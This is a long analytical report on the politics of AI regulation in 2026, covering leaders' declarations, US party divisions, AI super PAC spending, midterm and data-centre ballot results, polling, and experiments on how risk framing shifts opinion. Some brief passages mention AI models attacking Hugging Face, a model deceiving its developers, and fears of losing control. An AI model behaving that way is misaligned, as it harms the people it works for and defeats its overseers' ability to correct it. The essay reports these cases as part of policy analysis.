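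Seven weeks after signing the call, Anthony Albanese went further than it required by announcing legislation to make independent evaluation and incident reporting compulsory. Australia was not on the Dutch list of Paris signatories, yet its proposed duties are firmer than anything in the declaration. The call deserves little credit for this, because Albanese was responding to the June breach and would probably have wanted a law even if Stubb had never telephoned anyone. But it may have strengthened his position against any company that threatened to leave Australia over compulsory evaluation, since the company would know that 19 other countries had endorsed something similar.

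Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, had less room to act alone. Singapore depends on trade with both the United States and China, and in 2025 it hosted researchers from both countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. A call for common standards suits a small country that would rather not choose between two sets of rules. For the same reason, Wong had little to gain from asking either power to slow down. His signature is good evidence that he wanted cooperation on testing, but it doesn't show what he would do if the United States and China both refused.

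Carney had left it unclear whether his proposed "technology stability" body would limit the rate of progress. The texts he signed in September and November point towards ordinary standards, and neither would restrict how quickly companies improve their models. He may privately want such a restriction.

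## Parties, donors and voters in the United States

Foreign leaders can do little to restrain American AI companies without Washington's help, and both American parties are divided over whether to give it. Newsweek used votes and public statements to rate every sitting member of Congress on AI policy, from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a booster. In *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), it reported that the two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. There was also plenty of disagreement within each party, which the averages don't show.

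### The Republican split

Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, shared the administration's dislike of AI rules. In September 2025 he introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. He had also championed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed that July. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had negotiated a shorter ban with him, then abandoned the deal and helped to defeat the ban altogether. She thought it would leave children and artists unprotected. Cruz voted to remove the ban once he had lost, so fewer senators agreed with her than the 99-to-1 vote suggests.

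Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wanted much stricter rules for frontier models. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers of the most advanced systems take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them. The dangers it covered included loss of control. Fortune (2025) reported that Hawley also worried that data centres were spreading unchecked and could raise electricity prices.

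Outside Congress, the best-known Republican critic was Steve Bannon, a podcaster who was a White House strategist in Trump's first term. He has called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other people associated with Trump signed a letter asking him to require a government review of the most powerful models before their release. Humans First, a conservative group led by the longtime Trump supporter Amy Kremer, organised the letter. The signatories wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). They compared AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which governments already control strictly,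 and warned that the models could help people design biological weapons, break into infrastructure and manipulate financial markets. They also objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public.

This was a request for licensing, and it went further than the call that Stubb and 21 other leaders and ministers published four months later, which left the tests to companies' own protocols. Trump did not grant it, and three days after the letter became public he postponed an order that would only have set up voluntary tests. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that Sacks had warned Trump that a later administration could easily make the tests compulsory, which is what the letter's signatories wanted.

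When Trump signed a weaker order in June, Humans First welcomed it but warned that "Big Tech extremists" would not do the right thing voluntarily. Kremer said she knew Trump's "heart and soul" was with the American people. She and her allies were willing to criticise his policy but not to break with him over it.

Trump had reason to listen to them, because he won 69 per cent of the rural vote in 2024 and companies often build data centres in rural areas. Megan Mullin, a political scientist at UCLA, told AFP that the centres feed resentment among people who already feel that politicians neglect them. But in June she saw only the "simmering roots" of a backlash against AI.

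### Vance on companies "begging" for rules

Vance tried to speak to both groups of Republicans. On 14 September he compared frontier companies' "begging the government to regulate them" to a Trojan horse, but concluded only that "we just have to be careful". IANS noted in *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) that he did not say which companies he meant or what they hoped to gain. In Paris he had accused leading firms of wanting protection from competitors.

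The rest of Vance's answer was milder than Trump's posts about a hoax on the same day. Vance said there were "obviously risks to AI" and that the administration was concerned about them. He wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China, and thought Congress and the White House should agree on any rules so that they would last. He did not endorse a pause, and *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) described his remarks as pushback against both regulation and slower development. By early October he sounded more hostile. *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, said he had compared the excitement about AI and the attempts to regulate it to governments' response to Covid, which many Republicans regard as a great overreaction.

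A company's request for rules is weak evidence of a hidden motive, since a company that sincerely feared its own product would make the same request. It is more useful to look at what companies have given up and what they have paid for. Vance had a point about what they have given up. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, an opinion piece published two days later, noted that none of the executives calling for restraint had named a model whose release would be delayed as a result. When Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits again in December, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that they might simply want to block new competitors.

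The companies' political spending fits Vance's suspicion less well. Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for binding rules on frontier developers, including Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a network that wants light regulation. If OpenAI's leaders were trying to sneak strict rules past the government, it would be odd for its president to fund opposition to them. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, had nearly the opposite suspicion. He thought some industry leaders were asking for regulation while making sure that it would have little effect.

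### Democrats who want rules and Democrats who want delay

Democrats mostly agree that AI companies need binding rules, but many have not asked for slower development. Pritzker's Illinois law and Ted Lieu's kill switch bill would let companies improve their models as quickly as before. Sanders, who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, wants a pause, as do Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Greg Casar. On 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, supported a pause on advanced AI.

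Opposition to data centres is much more common among Democrats than support for a pause. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia in November had all campaigned on tough positions against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). A governor can reject a data centre because of its electricity use without a view on superintelligence. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic strategist who advised several campaigns, thought a national ban would be a mistake because some places want the investment.

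The party's activists also disagree about what the problem is. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, separates safety advocates, who fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic, from populists, who think the problem is who controls it. The two groups can support the same bill for a while. But breaking up the largest AI companies might satisfy the populists and not the safety advocates, because a system that nobody could control would be just as dangerous if a small company or a public agency built it.

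### What Sanders and Bannon agreed on

Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, organised the event, and several hundred people attended.

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon agreed that AI needs much tougher restrictions and that technology companies have too much power. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie". Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", as quoted by Curi (2026) in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Neither trusted Congress to act quickly. Sanders said it had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, and Bannon thought it would take too long to pass a law.

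| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | AI could destroy tens of millions of jobs, and companies are racing "towards a cliff" | A few technology companies rule over citizens |
| China | Negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI | Cut China off from American chips and technology |
| Who should act | Congress, with Trump negotiating the treaty | The president, by executive action |

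Their positions on China are hard to combine. Xi would have little reason to sign a treaty with a government trying to shut China out of AI. Bannon's position makes more sense as an answer to the race argument. He wanted to "quarantine" AI from the Chinese Communist Party and then regulate it at home, so that American companies could slow down without China catching up. This would work only if China could not advance without American technology, which is doubtful given how good Chinese models have become.

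The two plans would also give power to different people. Bannon's executive action would leave the decision to Trump, and Sanders called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing". Bannon and Sanders could support the same compulsory safety test, but each would probably reject the other's plan for slowing AI development worldwide. In his speech, Sanders asked AI executives to stop paying for campaigns against candidates who wanted "serious guardrails".

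### The political committees

Much of that money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they support. Gage put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of 6 November, using a tracker run by the news site Transformer. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

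| Committee or network | Where its money comes from | What it wants | Result in the November election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light regulation, with one federal law overriding the states' | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its non-profit arm), with smaller gifts from Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules on frontier developers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
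| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | To make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | Rules on AI and data centres | All six of its targets lost |

Committees that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million of Gage's total, and those that wanted less spent $27.9 million. The gap is surprising because Leading the Future, which wanted less regulation, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. It still had more than $20 million after the election and said it was preparing for 2028.

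The two largest networks each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wanted allies in whichever party won, and spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Public First thought AI safety would need support from both parties. It backed Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, who won, and Scott Wiener, a California Democrat who had written his state's law on frontier models.

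The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's law on frontier models, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending did not keep a supporter of regulation from winning. The spending may still have frightened other legislators who were considering such laws.

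In the general election, its largest expenditure was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

All ten politicians whom the two populist committees opposed lost, but the record is less impressive because nine were Republicans in a terrible year for their party. The committees' combined total of eleven targets counts Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both opposed him. Gage warned that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the wave against Republicans. Public First's results suggest that the wave mattered more, because most of the safety-minded Republicans it supported lost anyway.

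### The November results

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November. Franzen (2026) wrote in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including their first in Kansas since 1932. Since Democrats won in Kansas, they might have won in South Carolina even if data centres had not been an issue there.

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published its analysis were AI boosters. This isn't strong evidence that voters punished boosters, because most of the Republicans who survived may have been boosters too. Newsweek didn't give the figure for survivors, but Republicans in Congress leaned towards the boosters on data centres.

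The clearest votes on anything related to AI were local. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot contests, approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed them and rejecting 13 that would have supported them, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. These votes are better evidence of voters' views than the congressional results because the ballot questions were only about data centres. But most of the country had no such question on the ballot, and voters in the places that did may have been unusually angry.

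Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argued that the election would decide what happened to AI, even though most people had not based their vote on it. He expected Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 with compulsory testing and approval for the most powerful models. On the morning after the election, he thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. They would also have to keep supporters of testing and supporters of a pause voting together.

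Local restrictions on data centres could slow AI sooner than any law from Congress. Hashim cited a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If so, voters worried about their electricity bills may have slowed AI development more than campaigners for a pause did.

### What the polls asked

In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But only 3 per cent of respondents to NBC's October poll had named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, and only 1 per cent in a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal said AI drove their vote. Cygnal's Brent Buchanan said AI came last on the list.

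| Poll | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 2026 | Americans in general | An AI data centre in their own community | Seven in ten opposed it |
| Future of Life Institute, May 2026 | Republican voters | Government safety tests before a model's release | 79 per cent in favour |
| Same poll | Republican voters | Power to block models that threaten national security | 87 per cent in favour |
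| NBC, October 2026 | Voters | The most important issue facing the country | 3 per cent chose AI data centres |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | People who had voted | How much AI and data centres affected their vote | 56 per cent said they were a crucial or major factor |
| Cygnal, November 2026 | Voters | What drove their vote | 1 per cent chose AI |

The results are compatible because the questions are different. A voter who would probably pick the cost of living if allowed only one issue can still call five or six issues major factors when asked about each in turn. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than cited AI. So 56 per cent is a reasonable estimate of how many voters cared about AI, but far too high as an estimate of how many would have voted differently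 because of it.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) defended the larger figure. It pointed out that people worry about data centres mainly because they might raise electricity prices, so some of the voters who chose the cost of living were also thinking of data centres. That is plausible, but one answer per voter can't show how many were. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, acknowledged that Democrats who featured them in advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggested that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the issue did less to distinguish candidates. Democrats may also have run those advertisements in the harder races.

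CBS's exit polls suggest that Republican and Democratic voters agree about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most people who identified as Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. Democrats did gain some advantage from the issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported that battleground voters preferred them on AI data centres by 21 points, though the poll was for Climate Power, which has its own interest in the subject.

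The Future of Life Institute also had a stake in the result of its May poll, because it campaigns for the tests it asked about. Kahn's report does not give the number of people questioned or the exact wording. Republicans are likely to favour blocking anything described as a threat to national security. A harder question would have been whether they still wanted the tests if testing let China catch up. But 79 per cent is a large majority, and it would take a very slanted question to get that much support from a party that opposed testing.

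### Bills, jobs and children, or loss of control

None of these polls included a question about whether people feared losing control of AI. The NBC exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so its results don't distinguish voters worried about their water supply from those worried about human extinction.

Voters mostly talked to campaigners about ordinary life. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described data centres as "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered if the buildings would be used to spy on them. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo that they were afraid for careers they had just started. Kahn listed jobs, education and children's mental health among the public's main fears, and added that many religious Christians see AI as a kind of false god. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* called data centres a "convenient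 proxy" for larger debates, including over inequality and the power of billionaires.

Safety advocates have adapted to this. Michael Kleinman, who leads US policy at the Future of Life Institute, claimed in *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026) that voters wanted "strong and effective guardrails now". He criticised AI companies over chatbot companions for children, the replacement of workers, and data centres in communities that did not want them. He did not mention extinction or loss of control, although his institute had warned about both for years. Sanders also talked about jobs at the September assembly, where he called for a ban on superintelligence.

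A coalition built this way can win elections, but it may split when Congress writes a law. Someone who wants lower electricity bills might be satisfied by making data centres pay for their own power, as Albanese proposed in Australia. Someone who fears for their job may want limits on layoffs. Neither measure would help evaluators discover that a model was deceiving its developers. Voters' everyday concerns and concerns about AI safety still overlap somewhat. Mamo said voters felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". The voters were talking about their own lives, but people who feel that way may be easier to persuade that companies could lose control of their AI systems.

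### Voters, donors or events

Voters probably explain much of what politicians said about data centres. Reason described the issue as practically unknown in 2025. A year later, Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Mamo thought they were responding to public resistance, but said he had not seen their private polling. They might also have learned more about how the projects would affect the power grid.

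Events explain when politicians talked about loss of control better than voters do. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill within days of OpenAI's admission about the July attack, and Warren supported a pause the week after Coxon's resignation. No election or new poll came between either event and the response. But events cannot explain why some politicians had taken the same position earlier. Hawley introduced his testing bill about six months before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and Sanders was calling for a moratorium on data centres by January 2026.

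The effect of donors is the hardest to measure because committees usually support people who already agree with them. A senator who opposes regulation and receives $1 million from Leading the Future may not have changed any opinions. The best evidence of influence concerns access. Trump postponed his May order after calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg, though he gave China as his reason, as he had many times before. When Musk supported a slower pace in September, Trump ignored him, which suggests that Musk's money and friendship did not determine Trump's position.

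Better evidence would come from comparing similar politicians under different pressures, such as two Republicans with the same voting record, only one of whom has a proposed data centre in the district. Votes in the new Congress will also provide evidence. If members who received money from Leading the Future vote for compulsory testing in 2027, the money had little influence on their votes. If members who have announced their retirement support testing more readily than colleagues who face another election, fear of donors or primary voters was probably keeping some of those colleagues from supporting it.

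Trump spoke of working with Xi on guardrails both before and after his party's defeat, so the later remark was not necessarily a concession to the voters. In May, after meeting Xi, he told reporters that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Sixteen days after the defeat, he said in Shenzhen that he and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails".

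## Whether wording changes opinion: surveys and experiments

Politicians and campaigners choose their words assuming that wording changes minds, but ordinary polls cannot show whether it does. If support for regulation rises after a prime minister's warning, the warning may have persuaded people, or a cyberattack may have prompted both the warning and the rise in support. An experiment avoids this by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups and then asking everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the messages caused the difference.

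Researchers have tested some of the claims about wording in this dispute, but not the most important ones.

| Claim | Has anyone tested it directly? |
|---|---|
| Talk of extinction distracts people from present harms | Yes, for individual readers but not for governments |
| Voters respond more to warnings about jobs than about extinction | Partly, by asking people to choose between messages |
| Talk of a race with China makes people want to go faster | Only for military AI, several years ago |
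| Talk of a race makes developers and governments careless | No |
| Stories win legislators' attention | Yes, but not whether stories win their votes |
| A leader's own words change what supporters want done about AI | No finished experiment seems to have tried |

### Extinction and present harms

Critics of safety advocates often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants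 then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, and in the first experiment they made people slightly more worried. The main evidence that the headlines distracted people from present harms came from the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

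So worrying about extinction probably doesn't make people worry less about AI's other harms. But participants read a few headlines once, whereas politicians repeat a message for years. The experiments were also run two years before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and people might react differently to the same headlines now.

Governments may be easier to distract than readers, because a minister with one team of officials and time for one bill has to choose which problem to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The EU postponed its rules on hiring software but not those on the most capable models. This looks like distraction, but unfinished standards and lobbying may explain it just as well.

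*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each of them. One step is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment then made more people worry about where AI was heading.

### Which warnings move people

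Some research supports safety campaigners' shift to talking about jobs and children. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Each question asked people to pick the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second, and those about existential risk last.

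This method ranks the 18 messages against each other, but it doesn't show whether any of them changes anyone's mind. The researchers also wanted to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, so they had a stake in finding a message that worked. Their focus groups gave a reason to doubt the winning theme, because people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

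Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's energy use, a text about the energy AI could save, or no text. On a scale from −100 to 100, the text about energy use lowered people's view of AI's environmental effects by 29 points. But it raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points. The text about energy savings improved people's view by 21 points, and its effect on support for regulation was small enough to be due to chance.

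If this pattern holds generally, a politician can change what voters believe about AI much more easily than what they want done about it. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. This is weak evidence about politicians, because most people do not feel the loyalty or hostility towards an unnamed scientist that they feel towards Trump or Sanders.

### Talk of a race

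The most direct American test of race wording comes from a survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone in the experiment first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. In one, a national security official wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. In the third, the physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and wanted AI used for the good of all people.

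Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, a 27 per cent reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The official's call to stay ahead changed little, but the control group had also read that a race was beginning, so the experiment compared more race talk with less and doesn't show that race talk is harmless. It is unclear why Musk's warning worked when Hawking's did not, and with several messages and two questions, one result could be due to chance.

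Participants in Zhang and Dafoe's survey did not see racing and cooperating as opposites, though some politicians present them as alternatives. Participants weakly agreed both with investing more in military AI and with working hard to cooperate with China, and their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, worried more about how race talk affects the people developing AI. They argued that both the story of a race and a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. This argument is plausible but hard to test. Someone would have to show that a company or government took fewer precautions because of the talk and not because of real competition, which would have the same effect.

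*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use the AI race with China to resist regulation. It quotes Ted Cruz, who wanted to outrace China "in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The quote is good evidence of how politicians argue, but Cruz would probably have opposed the rules even without competition from China.

Two experiments on nationalism suggest that rivalry can change attitudes, though neither measured views on regulating AI. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded Chinese internet users of competition with the United States over AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese companies. They found that the conflict made people more willing to share their data. Cheng (2026) found that messages about a foreign technological threat made people feel less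 positive about a foreign AI system.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72 per cent of Americans rated their country's leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 for importance, but the question didn't include a trade-off. Change Research asked voters to choose in April 2026, and its *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported that most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The same voters can hold both views, but Trump could quote the first result to support his position and Amodei could quote the second to support his.

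Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations. They varied the features of each proposal at random to measure how much each one mattered. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The gap was clear in every country except China, where it could have been due to chance.

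The survey took place in December 2025, ten months after Vance's speech in Paris, so leaders' talk of opportunity had not won the public over. That talk may still have weakened the preference for safety, but there was no earlier survey of the same kind to check against. The survey also mentioned no drawbacks to the proposals, such as slower growth or a Chinese lead, and the word "safety" is attractive when people don't have to weigh it against anything.

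### Legislators and party loyalty

In late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, political scientists Schiff and Schiff tested whether stories or facts were better at getting politicians interested in AI (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics.

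*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* found that expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, compared with the plain description. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better. The emails about ethics did as well as those about competition, so talk of a race was no better at getting legislators' attention. But engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for a webinar, which doesn't commit a legislator to anything, and an assistant may have done it instead.

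Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, explain why Republicans and Democrats in the states could agree on AI so easily at first. Neither party owned the issue, and legislators could treat AI as a question of insurance pricing, for example, and defer to academics. Agreement became harder as AI got attached to subjects the parties already fought over, as when Trump called Biden's order "woke". But only about 2 per cent of the legislators they contacted answered their survey, and their case studies cover only laws that passed, which probably makes agreement look easier than it was.

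In June 2025, a study publicised by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans' views of AI were less polarised than their views of climate science. Its lead author, Dror Walter, said AI had not been politicised, "at least not yet". Fifteen months later, Trump called AI warnings a hoax and compared them to climate change.

Researchers could test the effect of such remarks quite easily by describing the same safety-testing bill to three groups of Republicans, telling one that Trump supports it, another that he opposes it and the third nothing about him. No one seems to have finished such an experiment on AI policy. The closest is a registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which ran from August to November 2026 and has not yet reported results. Its participants reflected on an aspect of their identity, such as their economic position, before dividing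 $100 between four organisations. The trial may show whether identity affects people's priorities on AI, but not whether a president can change them.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that Trump could sway his supporters. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* summarises a POLITICO experiment in which the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month more in tax for a bill he endorsed. But most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area even after Trump had said that communities opposing them would end up poor. He may have less influence over people's views on what is built near their homes.

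No one has shown that calling people "doomers" makes others believe them less. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling some of the 2,144 participants that a chatbot was biased against their party made it 28 per cent less persuasive. If people react to human speakers in the same way, Sacks could have made Amodei's warnings less persuasive just by questioning his motives.

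### How to measure a shift in framing

Researchers can check whether leaders have changed how they talk by counting words, coding passages by hand or with a language model, or comparing successive official texts.

Counting words is the simplest method and the most likely to mislead. Starmer's speech of June 2026 would score well on "safety", although he was talking about explicit images and children's phones. A count would also group the "pauses" in the Paris declaration of November 2026 with the one Sanders wants. It can also miss safety work that no longer carries the word, since Britain's AI institute dropped "safety" from its name but continued much of the same research.

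A more sophisticated approach looks for words that often occur together. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) did this with news articles and Twitter posts, and found that the news had relatively more about components, such as smart-home devices, while Twitter had more about issues, such as European law. A researcher who used newspapers for 2023 and social media for 2026 might therefore mistake a difference between the sources for a change over time.

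Someone who reads each passage can tell what "safety" means in it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) uses this kind of reading on six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, sorting passages of about three lines into themes and recording who testified. But another reader might sort the passages differently, and six hearings are too few to establish a trend.

Language models can code far more text. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) gives a model one sentence at a time from parliamentary speeches on AI, along with the debate's title. The model classifies each sentence by whether it frames AI in the political scientist Robert Entman's sense, for instance by promoting a particular cause or remedy. With so little context, it could easily miss that a speaker is quoting an opponent to disagree.

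Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used a model to read whole speeches. They collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and found 5,317 about AI and work. The model agreed with a human coder on whether a speech was about this topic in 97.8 per cent of 538 cases. It agreed with a second coder on 85.8 per cent of 190 speeches chosen to be difficult.

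Chueri and Törnberg found that AI's share of parliamentary speeches grew from 1.06 to 1.70 per cent. Of members' proposals for responding to AI's effects on work, 55 per cent were for investing in AI or helping people adopt it, and 22 per cent were for regulating or restricting it. Roughly nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view called AI a threat to work, while parties of the right, including the radical right, mostly called it an opportunity. These findings fit the turn towards opportunity in leaders' speeches, but the study did not cover talk of extinction or loss of control.

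They also found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity. A change in each side's share of speeches can therefore create a false trend. Suppose ministers call AI an opportunity in 80 per cent of their speeches and opposition members in 40 per cent. If each group gives half the speeches, the overall figure is 60 per cent. If ministers give three-quarters of the speeches the next year, it rises to 70 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

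Comparing summit declarations has a similar problem, because the signatories change. About twice as many countries signed in Paris in February 2025 as at Bletchley, so the Paris declaration may have dropped "catastrophic" because governments were less worried, or only because a larger and more varied group had to agree on the wording. Comparing what the same country said at each summit would help separate the two explanations.

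Shifts in political language are also easier to identify over a long record. In *Framing Migration*, Ghafouri, McNeil and colleagues (2025) used language models to study more than 75 years of British parliamentary debates and found that members had come to talk more about border control and illegal immigration and less about integration. Politicians have been arguing about frontier AI for only about three years, so a few prominent speeches can look like a trend.
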